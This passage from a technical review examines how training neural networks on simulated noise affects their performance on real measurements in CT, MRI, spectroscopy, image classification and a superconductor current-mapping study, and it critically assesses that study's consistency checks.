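| MSD-Net | Measured | 0.861 / 36.2 | 0.598 / 30.9 | 0.783 / 32.1 |

Kiss and colleagues conclude that training on simulated noise gave better projections but worse reconstructions. On real noise, only the U-Net produced better projections after training on simulated noise. After reconstruction, the U-Net had a higher PSNR when trained on simulated noise but a higher SSIM when trained on measured noise. A U-Net with an SSIM of 0.813 but a PSNR of only 18.5 decibels may have the shapes right and the overall brightness wrong. The results in the last column are clearer, because both networks scored higher on both measures when trained on measured noise. The networks trained on simulated noise also left the images that looked grainiest.

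The simulated noise roughly matched the real noise only in the PSNR of the reconstructed images (21.4 against 21.8 decibels), which the team had used to set the noise level. It was much weaker in the raw projections, where the PSNR was 25.7 decibels against 19.8 and typical errors were about half as large. Real noise also varied far more between slices, with a standard deviation of 4.7 decibels compared with 0.9.

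Some of the variation missing from the simulation comes from beam hardening. An X-ray tube emits many energies, and dense objects absorb the low ones first, but the simulation assumed a single energy. In slices with large or closely grouped stones, the real low-current images had streaks that the simulated ones lacked.

### Noise that shifts the average

Added noise usually has a mean of zero, but the noise in magnetic resonance images often does not. The scanner records a signal with two parts, each with its own Gaussian noise, and most software keeps only the combined magnitude, √(real² + imaginary²). Because a magnitude cannot be negative, weak signals come out too large on average. Statisticians call the resulting distribution Rician. If the noise in each part has size σ, its mean is

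μ = σ√(π/2) · L(−S²/(2σ²)),

where S is the true signal and L is a Laguerre function of order ½. The formula gives these averages:

| True signal | Average reading | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25σ | 1.25σ |
| 1σ | 1.55σ | 55% |
| 2σ | 2.27σ | 14% |
| 5σ | 5.10σ | 2% |

Averaging more magnitude readings reduces their scatter but not their upward bias, so random noise in the receiver becomes a systematic error in the image. Karat, Jallais and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic noise synthesis reduces bias and improves tissue microstructure estimation*, studied the consequences for diffusion MRI, where the most informative measurements are also the weakest. The problem is easy to overlook after the usual denoising because the remaining noise looks Gaussian but is still centred on the wrong value.

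They built their training data from the scan they wanted to analyse:

1. Estimate the original noise σ at every voxel, and also the smaller noise σ* that remains after processing.
2. Simulate a clean signal from the tissue model and replace it with its Rician mean, using a value of σ drawn from the scan.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a value of σ* drawn from the scan.

The team trained several estimators on 100,000 simulated signals and tested them on simulated brains with SNRs from 10 to 80. All were accurate at an SNR of 80. At low SNR, the estimator trained with zero-mean Gaussian noise became biased, and its maps lost much of the contrast between tissues. Including the Rician mean in training removed most of the bias, and including the remaining scatter as well made the estimates more precise. Replacing the main estimator, a collection of 200 decision trees, with a small neural network hardly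 changed the results.

On real scans, the estimator trained with zero-mean noise seemed to overestimate the share of signal from nerve fibres in white matter. An overestimate is expected because a floor under the weakest readings resembles the signal from water that fibres prevent from moving freely. The full noise recipe gave the smallest average difference between maps from a single scan (SNR about 8.8) and maps from the average of four scans (SNR about 23.5).

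Training with simulated noise depends on a good estimate of σ. When Karat and colleagues deliberately misstated σ by 10% or 20%, bias returned, and it grew as the SNR fell. According to the formula, underestimating σ by 20% for a signal of 2σ reduces the simulated excess from 0.27σ to 0.17σ, so more than a third of the error goes uncorrected. In their simulations, the standard estimation method consistently underestimated σ.

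Spectrometers also produce other kinds of non-Gaussian noise. Young, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OASIS*, trained four small networks to remove noise and backgrounds from spectra and to find and measure peaks. In experimental spectra with little noise, they had noticed small "dents" a few points wide that fit neither Gaussian nor Poisson noise. They therefore added noise from a skewed beta distribution, in which larger values are increasingly rare, on top of Gaussian noise. The larger dents reached 2.5% on their intensity scale, while the weaker Gaussian settings were around 0.1%. Gaussian noise that weak would practically never produce a disturbance 25 times its own size, so a network trained on it alone would probably treat a dent as a peak.

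Young and colleagues report that training with heavy Gaussian noise alone taught a network to find weak peaks, but could also make it predict false small, sharp peaks in noisy experimental data. Adding the larger dents made it more cautious. Their evidence for this is qualitative, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Photographs with unfamiliar corruptions

Image classifiers have been tested on larger departures from their training conditions. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained networks of the same design to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, with a single type of distortion for each network. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed near chance (6.25% accuracy) on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every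 pixel. A network trained on uniform noise also performed near chance on salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look similar to people.

Training on many distortions at once did not prepare networks for either of two noise types left out of training. Networks trained on eight conditions that excluded either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise had 11% to 14% accuracy on the excluded type, compared with more than 70% for networks trained on that type.

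Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found a more mixed pattern in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with and without Gaussian noise. They drew the noise level for each batch uniformly between 0 and 0.4, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. They tested the networks on corruptions from ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 benchmark, which applies artificial corruptions at five severities.

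| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Gaussian noise in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76% | 74% |
| Gaussian noise | 45% | 70% |
| Impulse noise (salt-and-pepper) | 42% | 68% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 42% | 52% |
| Fog | 57% | 47% |
| Contrast change | 44% | 36% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 51% | 57% |

The team explains the gains and losses in terms of spatial frequency, meaning how quickly brightness varies across an image. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so independent noise stands out most at high ones. A classifier trained with noise learns to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse patterns, which fog and contrast changes alter. To test this, the team added noise at chosen frequencies to small photographs. With noise at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the one trained with Gaussian noise.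 With high-frequency noise, the network trained with Gaussian noise made fewer errors.

Matching the frequencies of the disturbance is not enough, however. When Yin and colleagues trained on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, accuracy on the thickest real fog in the benchmark fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail with little loss of accuracy, but cannot ignore coarse variations because these carry much of the information in a photograph.

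A varied mixture of transformations did better than Gaussian noise. AutoAugment, a set of image changes that an automatic search selected for accuracy on clean images, raised average accuracy on corrupted small photographs from 77% to 86%, compared with 83% for Gaussian noise. AutoAugment beat ordinary training on all but one type of corruption, even though the team had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. The quantum-dot study also got its best results by combining several types of noise.

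The strength of the training noise also matters. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports that training with properly tuned Gaussian and speckle noise generalised surprisingly well to unseen corruptions and easily reached the previous best results on ImageNet-C. Tuning may partly explain why Gaussian training noise helped against impulse noise for Yin and colleagues, while uniform training noise did not help against salt-and-pepper noise for Geirhos and colleagues. The difficulty of the test probably contributed too, since Geirhos and colleagues reduced contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise.

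More recent tests still give good results when the training noise matches the test noise. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, found that corrupting 10% of the training images was enough to protect a classifier against the same corruption in the test, with little loss in performance on clean images. This result does not show how the classifier would perform under a different corruption.

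ImageNet-C has become easier for modern models. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that their average accuracy on it stays near or above 60%, while the same models score much lower on *LAION-C*'s new distortions. Researchers still use ImageNet-C, usually with additions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) combines ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions with 10 newer ones and 12 that imitate distortions in three-dimensional scenes. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adds six sensor and transmission faults, including dead pixels, and notes that different corruptions with the same severity number are not necessarily equally difficult.

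Large models trained on huge image collections are still vulnerable to noise and other image changes. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six of them, from OpenAI and Meta, on nine kinds of everyday change such as compression and brightness, and found them generally not robust. In *SwordBench* (2026), a test of image models such as CLIP on two object categories, Gaussian noise and shot noise were the only corruptions that lowered accuracy consistently across versions of the model. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which accuracy on clean images was only weakly correlated with robustness.

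### Why reconstruction and classification give different answers

Genzel and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise protected image-reconstruction networks against every kind of noise they tried, while the classifiers improved on some corruptions and got worse on others. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Genzel and colleagues used noise that was independent between readings and averaged zero, and Yin's classifier also improved on noise of roughly this kind. It did worse on fog and contrast changes, and the reconstruction tests included nothing similar.

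The diffraction and CT results support this reading. Those networks produced images, as reconstruction networks do, but lost accuracy when real noise replaced simulated noise. Producing an image therefore does not by itself protect a network against a mismatch between simulated and real noise.

The task probably matters as well. A classifier can identify the right category from different kinds of information in an image, and training noise can change which kind it uses. Yin and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs stripped of all but their finest detail. People could hardly see these images, yet accuracy still exceeded 50%. Classifiers that received only blurred patches of colour exceeded 30%. A network that drops one kind of information becomes vulnerable when a disturbance damages the other kind. A reconstruction network has to reproduce both coarse and fine structure, and its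 training error rises if it neglects either.

Part of the difference comes from thresholds. A classifier's answer jumps at the boundary between categories, so classifiers would look more fragile even if both kinds of network responded equally strongly to the disturbance.

Networks trained on uniform noise failed on salt-and-pepper noise, even though it is also independent between pixels. But salt-and-pepper noise replaces pixel values instead of adding to them. Replacing 20% of the pixels, half with black and half with white, lowers the picture's average contrast by 20%. Salt-and-pepper noise therefore combines random noise with a systematic change, which the additive noise in the reconstruction tests did not include.

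### Backgrounds, calibration shifts and missing physics

Training with independent noise on each reading prepares a network poorly for distortions that affect many readings together. The single peak from the smoothing example, with a width of 2 samples, shows why when it lies in a curve of 100 points. A network trained with independent noise again estimates the peak's height by matching the expected shape. Independent noise of 0.1 on every point then causes a typical error of 0.053, because the errors partly cancel. A constant background of 0.1 raises the estimate by 0.14, because every error has the same sign.

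Training with stronger independent noise does not reduce the background's effect relative to the signal, because it shrinks all the weights by the same factor. If the factor is 0.85, the network passes on 85% of any real difference in height and 85% of the background's effect.

Noise training still helps somewhat here. Clean training can leave behind arbitrary weights with which a background might cause an error far above 0.14, and noise training removes them. This may be why it helped against general flaws in the reflectivity model but not with the film whose whole curve had shifted sideways.

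Calibration shifts can be even more misleading when peaks overlap. Suppose two peaks of height 1 lie 5 samples apart, and a calibration error moves the whole curve by one sample. A network trained on the original positions estimates heights of about 0.81 and 1.14, so one chemical appears 41% more abundant than the other even though the curve contains no random noise.

Physics missing from the simulation is harder to describe with a simple shift or offset. In the CT study, the streaks around the stones depended on each object's density and what was next to it, and independent noise of any strength cannot reproduce that dependence.

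### Varying the simulator, using unlabelled data and fine-tuning

One remedy, often called domain randomisation, is to vary the simulator's parameters. In the single-peak example, the laboratory could add a different constant background, drawn from a wide range, to each simulated curve. The best weights then add up to zero, so any constant background cancels. The error from random noise rises only from 0.053 to 0.055.

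The more closely the added variation resembles the signal, the more it increases the error. If the simulator also adds a broad bump of width 4 and unknown height under the peak, the error more than doubles, to about 0.12, because the network can no longer use the part of the peak that a bump could explain. Training on wider variation therefore protects against more faults but makes weak signals harder to measure.

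*OASIS* uses this approach for backgrounds. The simulator splits each spectrum into as many as ten regions and then into short pieces with random slopes, some flat and some curved, and occasionally adds an abrupt jump. The trained networks corrected large jumps in a measured ultraviolet spectrum and removed a kind of spark artefact absent from training. They also found all 18 peaks of a measured Raman spectrum, although no training spectrum had more than 11, but these are single examples. The GABA project found that varying one parameter, the peak width, cut its two networks' errors on phantoms by about 21% and 6%.

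A second remedy uses measurements without known answers. The simplest version estimates the noise or background from these measurements and adds it to the simulation, as Karat and colleagues did. In the single-peak example, if 80 of the 100 points lie away from the peak and the random noise is 0.1, averaging those 80 points estimates a constant background of any size to within about 0.011. The simulator then has to cover a narrower range of backgrounds.

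One common form of domain adaptation adds unlabelled measurements to the labelled simulations during training and penalises differences between the network's internal signals for the two sets. This can fail if the two sets contain different proportions of each kind of sample. Suppose half of the simulated spectra contain a substance but only 10% of the measured ones do. If training makes the two sets of internal signals indistinguishable, the network will classify half of the measurements as containing the substance, so it must misclassify at least 40% of all the measurements.

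To train a denoising network, a laboratory can also pair each quick measurement with a slower one of the same sample, without knowing any physical parameters. In the diffraction study, training on such pairs instead of artificial noise cut IRUNet's error along ℓ by almost two thirds. The laboratory does not have to guess what the noise looks like, but the slow measurement may share systematic errors with the quick one, and the network will then learn to keep them.

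The third remedy, fine-tuning, trains the network further on a small set of labelled measurements after it has learned from simulations. Fine-tuning the Diraq line counter on about 320 labelled diagrams raised its accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points over training on simulations alone. The GABA project's gain came from a different task, so comparing the two gains doesn't show which method works better.

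In the single-peak example, a few labelled measurements are enough to correct the estimates if the background is always the same. A constant background of 0.1 makes every estimate 0.14 too high. Averaging the errors on ten labelled measurements gives this offset to within about 0.017, so subtracting the average removes most of it. If the background instead varies between measurements around an average of zero, subtracting the average error doesn't help. The network then has to learn new weights that ignore backgrounds, which usually takes more labelled examples or a simulator that includes backgrounds.

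## Measurements with no known right answer

Fine-tuning needs measurements with known answers, which researchers don't have when they measure something for the first time. The network's output may then be their only picture of what is there, and if the network misreads noise as structure, they can mistake the error for a finding. When a denoiser put a false gap into the spectrum of a copper-oxide superconductor, Kim and Kim could recognise the error because they also had a five-hour recording. Researchers without such a reference have to test their results for consistency, and every test of this kind misses some errors.

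### Mapping currents in a superconductor

In *Atomic-scale Imaging of Time Reversal Breaking Supercurrents in Bi2Sr2CaCu2O8*, Hu, Dawson and colleagues looked for permanent electric currents circulating in loops a few nanometres wide inside a copper-oxide superconductor. Other experiments had detected weak magnetic fields in such materials. Theorists had proposed current loops as the source, but nobody had observed the currents directly.

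The team used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tungsten tip so close to a surface that electrons jump across. At each point, the microscope sweeps the voltage and records how readily electrons flow. The resulting spectrum shows how many electronic states the material has at each energy. The tip then moves to the next point, typically 0.2 nm away. A superconductor's spectrum dips around zero energy and has a peak on either side. A current raises the energy of electrons that move with it and lowers the energy of those that move against it, so it splits the peaks and partly fills the dip.

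The analysis reads four parameters from each spectrum:

- The energy gap sets how far the peaks lie from zero.
- The broadening, which comes from the limited lifetime of the electronic states, blurs the peaks.
- V_H is the larger of the current's two velocity components along the crystal axes.
- V_L is the smaller one.

The spectrum does not determine which component belongs to which axis, or the sign of either, so eight different velocities give the same spectrum. All eight have the same speed, √(V_H² + V_L²).

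Hu and colleagues estimated that looking up each spectrum in a reference table would require about 1.6 billion entries, so they trained two networks instead. The first converts a spectrum into the four parameters. For this network, they simulated 3.5 million spectra, reserving a tenth for validation. The spectra had a sloping background and noise of 0.5% to 15%, redrawn in each epoch. The second network converts four parameters into a spectrum. Starting from the first network's answer, a program adjusts the parameters in 2,000 small steps to bring the second network's spectrum closer to the measured one. In one example map, this refinement raised the mean R² from 0.87 to 0.96.

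The second network trained on clean data, which is no weakness here, because its inputs are four exact numbers.

The resulting maps show a network of loops about 2.7 nm across, with speeds that average about 2,100 m/s and reach 4,000 m/s. Three samples with different chemical doping gave similar maps. Samples with lower doping were excluded because the team's physical model does not describe them.

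### What the training noise contributed

Hu and colleagues do not quantify how much adding noise during training improved results on experimental spectra, and they show no maps from a network trained without it. They could not have measured errors in the speeds, because the true speeds are unknown, but they could have compared the R² of networks trained with and without noise before refinement.

Refinement also tends to undo the shrinkage that noise training produces, which restores sensitivity to noise. In the earlier example of a weak component with measurement strength 0.01, training at the correct noise level gave a gain of 50. Refining the answer until it fits the reading exactly returns the gain to 100, the value for clean training. Stopping after 2,000 steps may preserve some protection.

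Training with noise may still have provided a better starting point. The team notes that several sets of parameters can produce similar spectra, especially when the data are noisy. Small adjustments usually lead to the nearest good fit, so the first network's answer can determine which solution the program reaches.

### Comparing the two halves of a spectrum

For a superconductor, the theory predicts that a current has the same effects at positive and negative energies, so the team analysed the two halves of each spectrum separately. Random noise is independent from one energy to another, so speeds that came from noise would differ between the halves. The two resulting speed maps were "virtually identical".

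This is the study's best evidence against random noise as the source of the loops. Hu and colleagues do not report a correlation coefficient, which would make the evidence easier to judge. If independent noise supplied half the variation in each map, the correlation between the maps would be 0.5, and a careful reader would probably see that they differ.

The comparison cannot detect an error that affects both halves alike. Slow 1/f noise can span the whole voltage sweep, and a flaw in the physical model can affect both sides of zero equally. For example, the simulations use one fixed set of electronic properties for each sample. If those properties vary across the surface, both maps could show the variation as differences in speed, and they would still agree.

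### A rival network without current

The team trained another network of the same design on simulated spectra with the speed fixed at zero, so it could fit a measurement only by changing the gap, the broadening and the background. They compared the two networks' fits at each speed and concluded that speeds below 1,250 ± 250 m/s are indistinguishable from zero.

A detection floor is necessary because a speed cannot be negative. If each velocity component had a random error of 1,000 m/s, the average reported speed would be about 1,250 m/s where no current flowed. Magnitude readings in magnetic resonance imaging have the same upward bias.

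The comparison itself favours the network with current, which has two more parameters to adjust. Suppose a current of strength v adds v·s to the spectrum, where s is a fixed shape, and the measurement contains only noise y. The best-fitting strength is

v̂ = (s·y)/‖s‖²,

and including it lowers the squared misfit by v̂²‖s‖². The improvement grows with the reported strength even though the true strength is zero. Hu and colleagues found that the advantage of the network with current increased with speed, but this simple model predicts such an increase with or without a current. To set a firm floor, they would need to know how much improvement noise alone can produce. The published average speed of about 2,100 m/s is well above 1,250 m/s, so the floor would have to be considerably too low before it threatened most of the map.

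### Good fits with wrong parameters

A poor fit would show where the physical model cannot describe the measurement. The team's refined fits generally had an average R² of about 0.95 or more. The map of R² had a correlation of 0.03 with the map of speeds along selected loops, so poor fits do not seem to have created the loops.

The parameters can be wrong even when R² is high. In the two-component example, an error of one standard deviation in the weak component changes the fit by only 0.01, which leaves R² at about 0.9999. Speed may be a similarly weak component, because a slow current and a little extra broadening both widen the peaks.

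Iagaru and colleagues showed that if an output fits a measurement to within the noise limit ε, any false detail in it changes the ideal signal by at most 2ε. A good fit therefore rules out false details that would cause larger changes, but not those that cause smaller ones. In one example, they trained a network with added noise to enlarge small images of handwritten digits. They left 4s out of the training set, so the network had to use the shapes of other digits. Given a small image of a 4, it produced a 9 that agreed with the image to within the noise limit.

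In *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems*, Haltmeier and Hwang (2026) distinguish false features that contradict the measurement, which they call unacceptable, from those that fit it, which they call unavoidable to some extent. Refining the parameters against the measured spectrum helps only with features that contradict the measurement.

Across four maps, the correlation between gap and speed ranged from 0.40 to 0.56, so one could account for 16% to 31% of the variation in the other. Currents may be faster where the gap is larger, or the fit may be assigning part of a change in the gap to the speed. Testing the network on simulated spectra with independent gaps and speeds would help distinguish these explanations, because any correlation in its answers would then come from the analysis.

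Hu and colleagues also checked spectra along individual loops. The theory predicts that a current along one crystal direction splits each peak into three, and a current at 45 degrees to it splits each peak into two. The measured spectra followed the predicted sequence around the loops. This test is partly circular because the analysis assigned the direction at each point by matching its spectrum to the same theory.

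The team's gap maps agree well with earlier studies, which supports the network's gap values but not its speed values. The closest outside check on the currents is that the team's estimated magnetic field, about 0.1 mT, is similar to the fields found with muons, particles that respond to magnetism inside a material. But the estimate is proportional to the width of the current path, which the team put at 0.14 nm, less than one pixel.

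### Testing whether the current adds up

Electric charge does not pile up in a steady current, so the current entering any point has to equal the current leaving it. Hu and colleagues argue that speeds produced by noise, or by confusion with the gap, would have no reason to obey this rule. They tested it across each map in four steps:

1. Take the four pixels next to a given pixel.
2. For each neighbour, allow the relevant velocity component to be +V_H, −V_H, +V_L or −V_L, since the spectrum does not determine which is right. This gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations.
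3. For each combination, calculate S = right − left + lower − upper.
4. Keep the combination with the smallest |S|.

The average result was 15 to 20 m/s, about 1% of the typical speed.

Searching through 256 combinations makes a small result likely for almost any map. In a perfectly flat map, where V_H and V_L are the same everywhere, 36 of the combinations give exactly zero. The team also slightly averaged neighbouring pixels before the test, which makes them more alike.

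Even a map of unrelated random speeds would do fairly well. With an average speed of 2,171 m/s and a standard deviation of 885 m/s, as in one sample, the 256 sums spread over about ±3,300 m/s (one standard deviation). They form 128 pairs that differ only in sign. If we treat the pairs as independent and the spread as bell-shaped, the smallest |S| averages

3,300/(128 × 0.8) ≈ 32 m/s.

If the map is smoother, with V_H and V_L each varying by about 100 m/s between neighbours, the 18 pairs that cancel in a flat map give an average smallest |S| of roughly 14 m/s. The reported 15 to 20 m/s lies between these rough estimates, so the search would produce about the same result without any real current.

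The search also chooses the combination for each pixel separately, so the same neighbour can carry current to the right in one sum and to the left in the next, which a real current cannot do. A stricter test would look for one assignment of directions that works across the whole map. The team could also have run its test on shuffled maps, or on maps of the gap, and compared the results.

In its other conservation test, the team measured the average speed across each branch where three branches of the network meet. At every well-defined junction, the largest speed equalled the sum of the other two. This test is harder to pass by accident, because three branches with similar speeds would fail it. The result depends on how the team chose the junctions and how close a match it required, and the team gives no numerical tolerance. The speeds should add in this way only if the branches have equal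 widths and equal densities of moving electrons.

### X-ray laser pulses

Dingel and colleagues also lacked labels, but they tested their networks only on simulations. Their X-ray pulses knock electrons out of a gas, while a second, infrared laser pushes the electrons in a direction that rotates over time. Sixteen detectors in a ring record the electrons' energies. The direction of the push shows when each electron left its atom, and so how the X-ray pulse varied in time.

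The team tested its networks at four noise levels on simulated pulses 4.85 femtoseconds long (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). The duration estimates had a typical error of 0.52 femtoseconds without noise and 1.2 femtoseconds with noise of up to ±30% of the brightest pixel's value. The team acknowledges that its noise model may not match the real instrument, which could also show electrical ringing or background from unwanted processes.

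The study did identify a filter that needs no label. It uses the "kick", the largest energy shift caused by the infrared laser, which is easy to estimate from the image and can also be obtained by other methods of analysis. On simulated data with a true kick above 5 eV, 94% of the duration estimates were within 1 femtosecond of the true value. Weaker kicks carry less information about time, so the team recommends discarding shots that have them. Like the quality check on quantum-dot diagrams, this filter removes measurements that are too poor to read. It would not remove a strong signal with an unfamiliar distortion. The team left uncertainty estimates to future work.

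### Flagging unfamiliar measurements

As a first check before training a network, *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends plotting summary quantities of the simulated data, such as averages or peak heights, and verifying that those of the real measurement fall within their range. This can miss subtler differences. A more thorough check is to train a model on the simulated data to estimate how probable a measurement is, then look for real measurements with an exceptionally low probability.

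Some networks can also lower their confidence when an input looks unlike the training data. An ordinary classifier with three categories has to divide its confidence among them, even when the input is pure noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for 2D XRD Interpretation Using Simulated and Experimental Data* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared such a classifier with one whose confidence depends on the distance between an input and the training examples. Both sorted X-ray diffraction images of metals into three crystal structures after training on simulated images and a few labelled measurements.

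| Test | Ordinary network | Distance-aware network, also adapted to real data |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-only images accepted | 100% | 0% |
| Images of silicon carbide, a structure outside the three categories, accepted | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy on metals left out of training | 29.1% | 50.3% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy on those metals | 65.2 points | 41.5 points |

The first two rows depend on the chosen acceptance threshold. With a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the noise images, the ordinary network would also have rejected about 37% of the valid ones. The last two rows matter more for discovery. The new metals had one of the three known structures, so the correct answer was among the network's options, yet the better network was right only half the time and was still far too confident. Its success with pure noise does not show that it would detect a weak real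 signal distorted by noise.

The mismatch between simulations and measurements can make error bars wrong, as well as answers. Conformal prediction, a common method for setting error bars, takes examples with known answers, finds the error that, say, 90% of the predictions stay below, and uses it as the margin for new predictions. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction*, set such margins for the formation energy of crystals using examples from a computed database. On crystal structures derived from real diffraction patterns, the 90% ranges contained the reference value only 54.6% of the time in development data and 81.1% in held-out data. The development set included failed analyses, and removing those raised its figure to 78.1%.

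Resetting the margins with 49 structures from real measurements raised the held-out figure to 95.3%, though the margins were then somewhat wider than necessary. The reset required reference values, which the team took from quantum-mechanical calculations, but no comparable reference exists for the currents in the superconductor.

Gravitational-wave astronomy can partly avoid this problem because its detectors record long stretches of noise in which researchers have found no signal. *BilbyFlow* (2026) describes a test that adds simulated signals to these recordings, so the right answers are known and the noise is real. As in the thin-film work of Starostin and colleagues, a calculation then weights the network's proposed answers by how well they explain the data. The share of proposals that remained useful after weighting, called the efficiency, was about the same in real noise as in simulated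 Gaussian noise.

The same weighting works on real events. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025) reports a median efficiency of 4.2% across 48 of them and notes that errors in the signal or noise model can lower this figure. A very low efficiency can therefore be a sign of a problem even when there is no label to check against, but a high one cannot prove that the physical model is complete, because the weighting uses that model too.

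Microscopists could adapt the injection test to estimate the false current that noise produces. They could simulate spectra without current, add noise taken from repeated measurements at one point, and run the full analysis, including the refinement and the search for loops. Any speeds and loops in the resulting map would be false, and their size would give a detection floor that does not depend on comparing two fits.
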